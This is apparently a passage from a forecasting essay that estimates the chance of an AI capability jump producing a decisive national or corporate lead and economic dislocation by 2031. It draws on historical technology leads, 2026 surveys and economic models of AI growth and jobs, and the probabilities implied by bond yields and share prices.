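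No one knows how large a lead would be decisive. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody he asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. The lead required depends on the kind of dominance.

*Commercial* dominance means that rivals cannot win back customers. A one-year lead might be enough in work where small errors are expensive, such as drug discovery. In other markets, customers may prefer a cheaper, less advanced model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was eight months behind the frontier, cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

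Economic dominance, in which one country outproduces all the others together, takes longer. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output. To reach three quarters, its economy would have to grow ninefold relative to the rest of the world. If it grew 20% a year and everyone else grew 3%, this would take about 14 years. Even if American output doubled every year, it would take more than three years, assuming the technology did not spread. Economic dominance by 2031 would therefore require an early jump and unprecedented growth.

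Military dominance could come sooner if cyberattacks alone could disable an opponent. Otherwise it requires many physical weapons and confidence that no nuclear missile would get through. Even a leader that was 95% sure of stopping retaliation would be taking an enormous risk.

### Technological leads in the past

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months from June 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and was unwilling to start another war. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had helped Soviet scientists copy the American design.

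Britain's lead in cotton spinning lasted longer and brought greater commercial success. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered mill at Cromford in 1771, and Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting their machines. A German entrepreneur nevertheless opened a copy near Düsseldorf in about 1784. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. British manufacturers still dominated the world cotton trade for much of the following century, because they kept improving their methods and had built an industry that newcomers couldn't quickly reproduce.

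A British lead in jet airliners ended differently, because the leader had to stop for safety reasons and a later entrant overtook it. The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952, more than four years before any other jet airliner. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet. De Havilland spent years redesigning the aircraft, and Boeing's larger 707, which entered service in October 1958, soon took most of the market.

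All three leads would easily have met a test that required a one-year advantage to last six months. Only cotton brought lasting commercial dominance, and none of the three gave its holder control over its rivals. People remember these cases because the leads were unusually long, so we can't use them to estimate how often a jump creates such a lead. But the cases do suggest that L, as defined for this forecast, is much easier to achieve than dominance.

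### A range for P(L given J)

The lead formula gives a rough starting point. Combining three possible speed-ups (3, 5 and 10 times) with three possible time leads for a company (2, 3 and 6 months) gives nine cases, treated here as equally likely. Six of them produce a gap of at least 12 months, but only three do if leaks let followers move at twice the ordinary pace. For a country, with leads of 6, 7 and 9 months, all nine cases produce a gap of at least 12 months, or seven if followers move twice as fast.

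Some of these gaps would not last six months, because the leader would pause, a rival would steal the model or the fast period would be too short. Other jumps would give no one a decisive lead, because several developers would adopt the new method at almost the same time, as happened with reasoning models. These failures might remove between a quarter and half of the cases that pass. That range is a judgement, since no data measure it directly.

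| Who must lead | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| One company, ahead of all others | 6/9 × 3/4 = 50% | 3/9 × 1/2 ≈ 17% |
| One country, ahead of all others | 9/9 × 3/4 = 75% | 7/9 × 1/2 ≈ 39% |

A company that is a year ahead of every rival also puts its country a year ahead, so the second row includes nearly all the cases in the first. P(L given J) is roughly 40% to 75% if either kind of lead counts, and roughly 15% to 50% if one company must lead all the others. The probability of actual military or economic dominance should be well below both ranges, because the United States is already more than halfway to a one-year lead over China without dominating it.

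## What would happen to output, jobs and profits?

No study estimates how likely the economy is to change abruptly after a jump in AI capability and a decisive lead. Two studies from 2026 come close, since both examine how very capable AI would affect growth and jobs by 2030. Their best-known results look incompatible. Forecasters in one expect growth of around 4% a year if AI progress is rapid, while an economic model in the other produces 15% a year in its extreme scenario.

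### A survey of economists and forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They first forecast the US economy taking everything into account. They then forecast it under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and gave each scenario a probability.

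In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish years-long projects in months or days, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

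Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18%. Every group thought it the least likely of the three scenarios. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | All things considered | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
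| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Labour's share of income, 2030 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 24.2% |

The growth figure of around 4% in the study's summary matches the median forecast of all the experts for 2045 to 2049, not for this decade. AI company staff and policy researchers forecast growth of 3.7% a year for 2025 to 2029 and 5.3% for 2045 to 2049, which is higher than the economists' forecasts. The economists expect rapid progress to reduce the labour force to 55% of adults by 2050, with AI accounting for around 10 million of the lost jobs.

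There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability distributions for the rapid scenario, growth in 2025 to 2029 ranged from 1.2% at the 10th percentile to 6.4% at the 90th. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives about a 12% chance of average growth above 6%, the threshold in the test for E.

The study also found that about 80% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts reflects each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounts for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for only 0.3%. Some of that 16% may actually be disagreement about the AI itself, because two people can picture different systems when they read the same scenario.

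Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The researchers also suspect that the historical charts in the survey drew forecasts toward the past. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### A model of AI and work

Korinek and colleagues built their model for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company with an interest in how people see the technology. It divides the economy into tasks and workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, such as managers, programmers and office staff, make up 62% of employment, and AI can do some of their tasks. It can't do the tasks of the other group, which includes builders, electricians and care workers. To a first approximation,

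productivity gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can help with × share of those done with AI × gain on each

The last term is a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2% by 2030, and in the extreme scenario 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%. The full model gives slightly lower figures.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
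|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
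| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Unemployment rises because firms are slow to cut cognitive workers' pay and lay people off instead, and because a laid-off programmer can't quickly become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 15.2%. The same shock could therefore meet or miss E's unemployment threshold, depending on how quickly wages adjust.

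Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because GDP is a third larger and labour's share is a quarter smaller. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81%.

The extreme scenario meets E's thresholds for both growth and unemployment. The substantial scenario meets neither, although Korinek and colleagues describe AI in that scenario as more significant than the internet. Its 5.4% growth would still exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

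There is good reason to doubt the 15.4%, because it requires 56% more capital than the economy would otherwise have had. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the economy would have to add nearly two years' worth of GDP in capital over three and a half years. This would take extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year. Korinek and colleagues assumed a generous supply of capital because firms can build data centres quickly and raise money for them worldwide. In a version with scarcer capital, GDP ends up 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%. If that gap opened on the same schedule, growth in the final year would be about 11%. Without any extra capital, it would be at most 8%, and less after subtracting the output of people who had lost their jobs.

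Other simplifications make the model understate how much AI could change the economy. It leaves out robots and the possibility that automated research speeds up automation. It also omits financial crises and the fall in spending that follows mass layoffs, so it can't produce a slump like the one in the Citrini memo.

The working paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic won't say which is more likely, and an Anthropic economist told Axios that none of them is predetermined (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Anyone can enter their own assumptions in an online version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

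### Why the results are so far apart

Much of the difference is a matter of dates. The survey asked for average growth over five years, whereas the 15.4% is growth in the last year of an accelerating path. With GDP in 2024 set at 100, the economy without AI reaches about 102 a year later. Average growth over the following five years is then

extreme: ln(149.3 ÷ 102) ÷ 5 = 7.6% a year

substantial: ln(122.1 ÷ 102) ÷ 5 = 3.6% a year

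The economists' 3.3% for rapid progress is therefore close to the model's *substantial* scenario. The same adjustment could matter for E. A five-year average of 3.3% could mean 2.5% growth for four years and 6.5% in the final year. But most economists probably didn't have such a late surge in mind, since their median for 2045 to 2049 is still only 3.5%.

The remaining gap arises because the economists expect firms to use AI less than the model does. The survey's rapid scenario describes more capable systems than the model's extreme one, in which AI can help with half of all tasks and none of the physical ones. The economists forecast that the share of work assisted by AI would be 16 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If an assisted hour counts as a task done with AI, the model's formula gives 0.6 × 0.16 × 0.45 = 4.3% more productivity over five years,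 or 0.9 points of growth a year. The economists' growth forecasts differ by 1.3 points, which is consistent with moderate use of AI and some extra investment.

The extreme scenario needs much faster adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. For that share to reach 30% by the start of 2030, it would have to grow 21-fold, doubling about every nine and a half months. AI would also have to do 90% of that work without a person and create no new tasks for people.

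Forecasts also seem to depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. Given the typical answers, the model implies average growth of about 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2029. In the other survey, which asked for growth forecasts directly, members of the public predicted 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, but people may expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect.

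Published models differ even more widely. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In Korinek's earlier model of an economy with AGI, productivity grows more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Acemoglu's low central estimate evidently doesn't rule out concern about a much larger change, since according to Fortune he was among more than 200 people who signed a letter in July 2026 warning of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

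### Weak links and slow adoption

Even free AI labour has a limited effect if people still have to do the rest of the work. Suppose a town has 50 designers and 50 builders, and each new house needs equal amounts of design and building. AI then makes design free. The 50 designers lose their jobs, but the town can't build houses any faster because it still has only 50 builders. Once all the designers have retrained as builders, the town can build twice as many houses as before, but no more than that until someone automates building.

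Real economies are more flexible. People can buy more of whatever becomes cheap, such as better-designed houses. Korinek and colleagues allow for this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that a 10% rise in one task's relative price reduces its relative use by about 5%. If half of all tasks fall to a fraction c of their old cost and workers move freely, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (0.5 × √c + 0.5)²

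If the cost of half of all tasks falls tenfold, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. A hundredfold fall raises it to 3.3 times, and a fall to zero raises it to only four times. If the displaced workers never found new jobs, making those tasks free would only double output.

The weak link gains the most from automation elsewhere. In the housing example, builders become scarce and can charge more, and in the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third for the same reason. Resources can be weak links too. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* points out that computers and robots can multiply, but land, raw materials and perhaps energy can't, so those resources may take a growing share of income.

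Weak links limit the total gain, but the speed of adoption determines whether the gain comes fast enough to pass E. In the strict housing example, output doubles. That would still raise growth from 2% to 6% a year if it took 18 years, but to less than 4% if it took 40. Economists in the survey most often gave slow adoption as a reason for expecting modest growth, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

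AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a firm that already uses an AI service can switch to a better model without rebuilding its factory. But E allows only two years after the jump. A bank can replace its customer service model in that time, but it may not be able to reorganise its lending, satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff. Jobs could therefore change before output does, especially if firms stop hiring because of what they expect AI to be able to do soon.

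### What one dominant seller would change

Neither study assumes that anyone has a decisive lead. Survey respondents considered capable AI without being told who would own it, and the model assumes competitive markets, where prices stay close to costs.

Suppose a person processes an insurance claim for $100. The leader's AI can do it for $10, and the best rival's AI can do it for $40, including the cost of having someone correct its mistakes.

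| Who can sell AI for this task | Price | Seller's profit | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers with equally good systems | $10 | none | $90 |
| The leader and its weaker rival | just under $40 | about $30 | about $60 |
| The leader alone | just under $100 | about $90 | almost nothing |

If the insurer switches, the claims handler loses the work and the economy saves the same $90 of resources in all three cases. But an insurer that saves almost nothing has little reason to switch, so a dominant seller could slow adoption by charging too much. The seller could also enter the insurance business itself and keep the savings, which would bring rapid change for existing insurers.

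Cheaper followers such as DeepSeek can hold down prices for ordinary work, but the leader can charge far more for tasks only its system can do.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, scarce capital has an effect similar to a high price for AI. It lowers the average wage in the extreme scenario from nearly 10% above its path without AI to 9% below it. In another version, with less capable AI that mostly replaces workers, GDP rises 7.2% while labour loses income equal to 4.3% of GDP. A decisive lead could have similar results, because customers could buy only as much of the best AI as one developer's chips could run.

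Very few owners would then receive most of the profits. Karger and colleagues cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI strengthens "superstar" firms and directs their profits to the richest countries. The owners of rival developers and of companies whose products the leader can replace would lose much of their wealth. If companies worth 40% of a share index lost three quarters of their value and the rest stayed level, the index would fall 30%. Gains by the leader would offset this only if its shares were in the index.

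The effect on tax revenue depends on whether governments can tax those profits. As an illustration, suppose a government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income. Without AI it collects

0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 15% = 21% of GDP

In the extreme scenario, labour income hardly changes and capital income rises 81%, so revenue rises to about 26% of what GDP would have been. If the extra capital income isn't taxed, revenue stays at 21% while unemployment triples. Korinek and colleagues estimate that fully compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Countries that lost the jobs but didn't host the leader would be in the most trouble. Research cited by Karger and colleagues finds that taxing capital becomes more important as wages shrink, but is difficult in economies open to foreign investment.

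### How often the economy passes these tests without AI

The US economy has crossed each of E's thresholds since 1980. The table covers 1980 to 2025 and uses calendar-year growth and S&P 500 closing prices.

| Test | When the US met it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth above 6% | 1984, 2021 | Recoveries from recessions |
| Unemployment up 3 points in 12 months | 2009, 2020 | Financial crisis, pandemic |
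| Shares down 30% in three months | 1987, 2008, 2020 | Crash, financial crisis, pandemic |
| Shares up 30% in three months | 1982, 1999, 2009, 2020 | Rebounds from market lows |

The economy met at least one test in 8 of the 46 years. Of all the possible five-year periods, 25 of 42, or 60%, contain at least one such year. A crossing between 2027 and 2031 would therefore be weak evidence of an AI dislocation. Suppose a forecaster gives a dislocation a 5% chance and then learns only that the economy passed one of the tests. A dislocation guarantees a pass, and otherwise the chance is about 60%, so the updated probability is

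0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 8%

Growth and unemployment together would be more informative than growth alone. Both years of growth above 6% followed deep recessions, when idle workers and factories came back into use. Growth above 6% from an economy already near full employment would be much harder to explain without a new technology, and rapid growth with rising unemployment would be even stranger.

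### A range for P(E given J and L)

The two studies bear mainly on growth and jobs. A reasonable lower estimate for passing either test is 15%. This is slightly above the survey's 12% chance of average growth above 6%, because a single fast year is more likely than a five-year average that high, and a rise in unemployment would also count. Some evidence supports a much higher estimate. Among AI company staff and policy researchers, 36% forecast average growth of at least 5% if progress is rapid, and a final year well above that average would pass. A jump may also produce more capable AI than the rapid scenario describes, at least for cognitive work. But the upper estimate is kept to 35% because a dominant developer might charge high prices or keep its system to itself, and two years is a short time for firms to reorganise.

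Share prices could pass their test before output or employment changed, because investors can react as soon as they learn of the jump. They might also have expected it, learn of it gradually or not hear about it at all, and the leader's gains could cancel out other companies' losses. If growth and unemployment both fail their tests, a 20% to 40% chance that shares pass theirs because of AI is a judgement, not a measurement. Combining the two gives

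low: 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%

high: 1 − 0.65 × 0.60 = 61%

P(E given J and L) is therefore roughly 30% to 60%. The upper half of the range applies if the lead is held by a country whose companies still compete with one another, since competition would lower prices and speed up adoption. The lower half applies if a single company holds the lead and uses its best system mainly for its own research.

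## What probability do market prices imply?

Investors who expected an AI dislocation would already be trading on it, so current prices should contain some information about its probability. To extract that information, a forecaster has to assume what an asset would be worth in a dislocation and separate AI's effect on the asset's current price from other influences.

### The interest-rate argument

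The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates in an essay at the start of 2023, which they later turned into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could make people rich or kill them. If investors thought it was coming soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high. In its simplest form,

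real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth

Impatience includes the yearly risk of dying. Risk aversion measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. At a risk aversion of 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. With that risk aversion and impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

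Because 30% growth is uncertain, the essay's full model includes a chance each year that transformative AI arrives. If it does, the model assigns an 85% chance to growth jumping to 30% a year and a 15% chance to everyone dying.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from the end of 2022 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
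| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The prospect of either riches or extinction from AI discourages saving, which raises real interest rates, so the relative odds of the two hardly matter. At the end of 2022 the US 30-year real rate was only 1.6%, and real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined. They concluded that market prices implied a very low probability of transformative AI within ten years.

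### What yields imply in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The best measure is the yield on inflation-protected Treasury bonds, whose value rises with consumer prices. The 30-year real yield was 3.19% on 23 November, according to the German article *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that an auction of 10-year inflation-protected bonds on 19 November produced the highest real yield since July 2002.

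The 30-year rate is 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, interpolating in the table gives a probability of about 26% over roughly two decades.

The 10-year yield allows a calculation closer to the period to 2031. It was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, when investors paid 85 cents for a dollar of purchasing power ten years later. At 2.91% they pay 75 cents, which is 12% less. Then

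probability = fall in price so far ÷ fall in price if the event were certain

Suppose the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, and AI raises growth to 30% a year only in the second half of the decade. After those five years, people would be 3.4 times as rich as they would have been. With a risk aversion of 1, a future dollar would be worth 70% less to them, so the implied probability would be 12 ÷ 70, or 17%.

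| What AI does | Implied probability, risk aversion 1 | Implied probability, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 6% for five years | 69% | 38% |
| Raises growth to 30% for five years | 17% | 13% |
| Causes human extinction | 12% | 12% |

The probability in the first row is high because modest growth would barely change a bond's value, so only a large probability could explain a 12% fall in price. Yields can therefore limit the probability of extreme outcomes within ten years, but they put almost no limit on the probability of a dislocation that only just passes the growth test in E. They also contain no direct information about a decisive lead, since ten evenly matched developers could produce the same growth.

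The implied probability depends as much on the assumed starting rate as on the scenario. In the essay's model, the real rate without any prospect of transformative AI is 2.8%. With that baseline instead of 1.6%, the current 10-year yield implies a probability of less than 2% for the 30% growth scenario.

### Other reasons for high yields

*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it. But real yields also respond to Federal Reserve policy. They rose from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November. Under the method above, that rise would imply a two-percentage-point increase in the probability of human extinction, but a second article titled *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes it to expectations of a tougher Fed.

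Heavy borrowing may also explain the rise in real interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. AMRO, a research organisation that monitors Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. On the days the issues were announced, the 10-year Treasury yield rose about 3.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). Companies borrow for data centres because they expect AI to be profitable, and they can expect that without expecting 30% economic growth.

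Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields instead. AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November but yields hardly moved, which he takes as evidence that AI had not been holding them up. In one week in October, however, yields fell along with technology shares. The Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5% and the 10-year yield fell about 17 basis points, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Two weeks are too few to settle the question, but the Fed, deficits and corporate borrowing are all pushing yields up, so expectations of transformative AI probably account for only a small part of the rise. The 17% probability of explosive growth within ten years is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit than as an estimate. Even that limit could be too low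 if something else, such as cautious saving by worried households, has been holding yields down.

### Do yields rise when AI improves?

If the interest-rate argument is right, an impressive new model should raise yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell instead, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

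One test of whether chance could explain the falls repeats the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, results as extreme as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30 days. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the averages make it look.

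Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, so bonds seemed to respond to news about AI progress. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chip designer Nvidia showed a clear response.

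Taken literally, a simple version of the interest-rate model implies that each release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over the 30 releases, the fall in probability adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9% and lower it by that much while AI was improving quickly. Andrews and Farboodi also look for other explanations.

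One possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change in the price of insurance against a US default. Another possibility is that the gains from AI go mainly to rich households, which save much of what they receive and so push interest rates down.

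Adding more models changes the result. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 models, including 23 with open weights. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases where the Metaculus forecast had moved earlier and those where it had moved later, which weakens the claim that yields respond to the speed of progress. Investors may care more about who profits. A closed model concentrates the gains in one company, while an open one lets many firms borrow and invest. But the sample is small, and open and closed releases may coincide with different economic news.

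Economic theory also doesn't settle whether expectations of transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealth will determine how much automated labour each of them controls. This competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Andrews and Farboodi describe a later model by Maresca in which AI can raise growth and *lower* the safe interest rate, because the gains go to owners of riskier assets. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI brings valuable new goods instead of more of the existing ones, people may want to save to buy them.

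The release studies therefore undermine any precise probability estimate based on yields. Such an estimate assumes that better prospects for AI raise interest rates, but the best direct test of that assumption found the opposite.

### Reading a probability from share prices

The same method works for shares. Suppose a sector would be worth 100 in normal times and 40 in a dislocation, and its price falls from 100 to 90. If p is the probability of a dislocation,

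90 = 40p + 100(1 − p), so p = 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17%

This is a *risk-neutral probability*, which mixes what investors believe with how much they value money in each outcome. Someone who has just lost a job needs an extra dollar more than someone in a boom. If investors value a dollar in a dislocation twice as much as a dollar in normal times, they will pay extra to avoid shares that collapse in one. The 17% then overstates their belief. Converted into odds, it is 0.2 to 1, and

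believed odds = risk-neutral odds ÷ relative value of a dollar = 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1

Odds of 0.1 to 1 equal a probability of 9%. If the dislocation were a boom that made investors rich, they might value a dollar half as much as usual, and the same price would imply that they put the probability at 29%.

A fall to 90 may also have nothing to do with a dislocation. If investors expect ordinary competition to reduce the sector's profits permanently by 10%, its normal value falls to 90 and the implied probability falls to zero. If they expect profits to be 5% lower, the normal value is 95 and the probability is 5 ÷ 55, or 9%. Higher interest rates would also reduce the normal value. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. The sector's value of 40 in a dislocation is also a guess. If it were 70, the original calculation would give 33%.

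### What moved AI-related shares?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that appeared cheap to train, and investors worried that future AI would need fewer chips. The fall was not evidence that investors expected a dislocation, even though it followed progress in AI. If anything, a cheap Chinese model close to the frontier made a decisive American lead less likely.

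The software sell-off of early 2026 came closer, because investors feared that AI would work too well. New tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and edits programs, made them doubt the prospects of companies that sell software and professional services. By late February, software shares were a third below their recent peak, and IBM fell 13% on 23 February alone, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. With the values of 100 and 40 above, a fall of a third implies a 56% chance of a dislocation. Yet the S&P 500 had barely changed since the end of 2025. Investors seem to have expected AI to move profits from some companies to others, which requires neither a decisive lead nor a slump.

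The Citrini memo, which Citrini called a scenario and not a forecast, helped to drive that sell-off. In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, profit margins rise, and the companies spend the extra profits on more AI. Share prices are near a record in October 2026. But the dismissed workers take worse-paid jobs and spend less. Output that the memo calls "Ghost GDP" appears in the national accounts but no longer reaches consumers, and the boom turns into a slump.

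Citadel Securities replied that companies adopt new technology gradually and that demand for software engineers was still growing. It also argued that very fast automation would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. This rise in price would slow the Citrini spiral, though by less if better software keeps making AI cheaper to run.

In March 2026 the Clark Center, which polls economists, asked its finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed. One of the experts, Anil Kashyap, said large organisations respond much faster in the Citrini scenario than is plausible. The poll is evidence against a confident forecast of falling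 share prices, but the experts didn't estimate how likely the boom was or consider a dominant developer.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April drew attention to AI hacking, which can raise a company's share price as well as lower it. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, more than doubled in the six months to September, reaching nearly 200 times forecast earnings. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* attributes some of the rise in cybersecurity shares to fears of AI-enabled attacks. A six-month rise doesn't show the effect of one model on its own, and it reflects demand for protection more than a belief that Anthropic would dominate its rivals.

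Since September, investors have mostly worried that AI will earn too little. The Straits Times linked the October fall to signs of slower revenue growth at Anthropic and falling prices for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In early November, Brooks described concern about tighter rules for data centres. By 20 November, global shares were heading for their longest losing streak in more than three years, and Bloomberg's *Treasuries eye longest rally in five months on haven demand* cited growing doubts about AI valuations and spending. These falls look more like the start of an investment bust than a response to a capability jump. Even a much larger fall for the same reasons would fail E's attribution test.

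### Should people who expect upheaval trade on it?

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet on it in financial markets. If they are right, signs of trouble should affect prices before the catastrophe itself, so successful trades would make their warnings more credible.

The case for this challenge is that prices can reflect what people know but have no other reason to reveal. Chow and colleagues cite the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. The government kept the bomb's materials secret, but the shares of lithium producers rose 461% while those of companies producing radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from these prices that the bomb used lithium. If AI researchers know that a jump is close, their trades could reveal it in the same way.

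Anyone who believes in short AI timelines could also expect a large profit from trading on that belief. Chow and colleagues estimated that a 3-percentage-point rise in long-term real rates would reduce the value of long-dated US government bonds by about $1 trillion. A trader who had bet against those bonds could gain part of that amount.

But traders can be right about AI and still lose money. Many investors who were betting on higher yields in October 2026 lost money in the 17-basis-point fall. A trader using borrowed money may have to close the position before the forecast comes true. Traders can also make money for reasons unrelated to AI. Since the end of 2022, the 1.6-point rise in 30-year real yields would have reduced the price of a bond fund with a duration of 20 years by about 32%, before interest. A trader who bet on such a rise because of AI would have gained from the price change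 even if deficits and the Fed caused all of it, so the profit would be weak evidence about AI.

Traders can't profit from betting on some outcomes. No one can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and if AI systems took control, the human counterparties to a contract might be unable to pay. An extremely fast takeoff might also happen before prices could move. Ordinary insurance doesn't supply the missing prices. Hindustan Times reports that a body that writes standard insurance policies has released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many kinds of claim, because insurers have so little evidence for pricing the risk.

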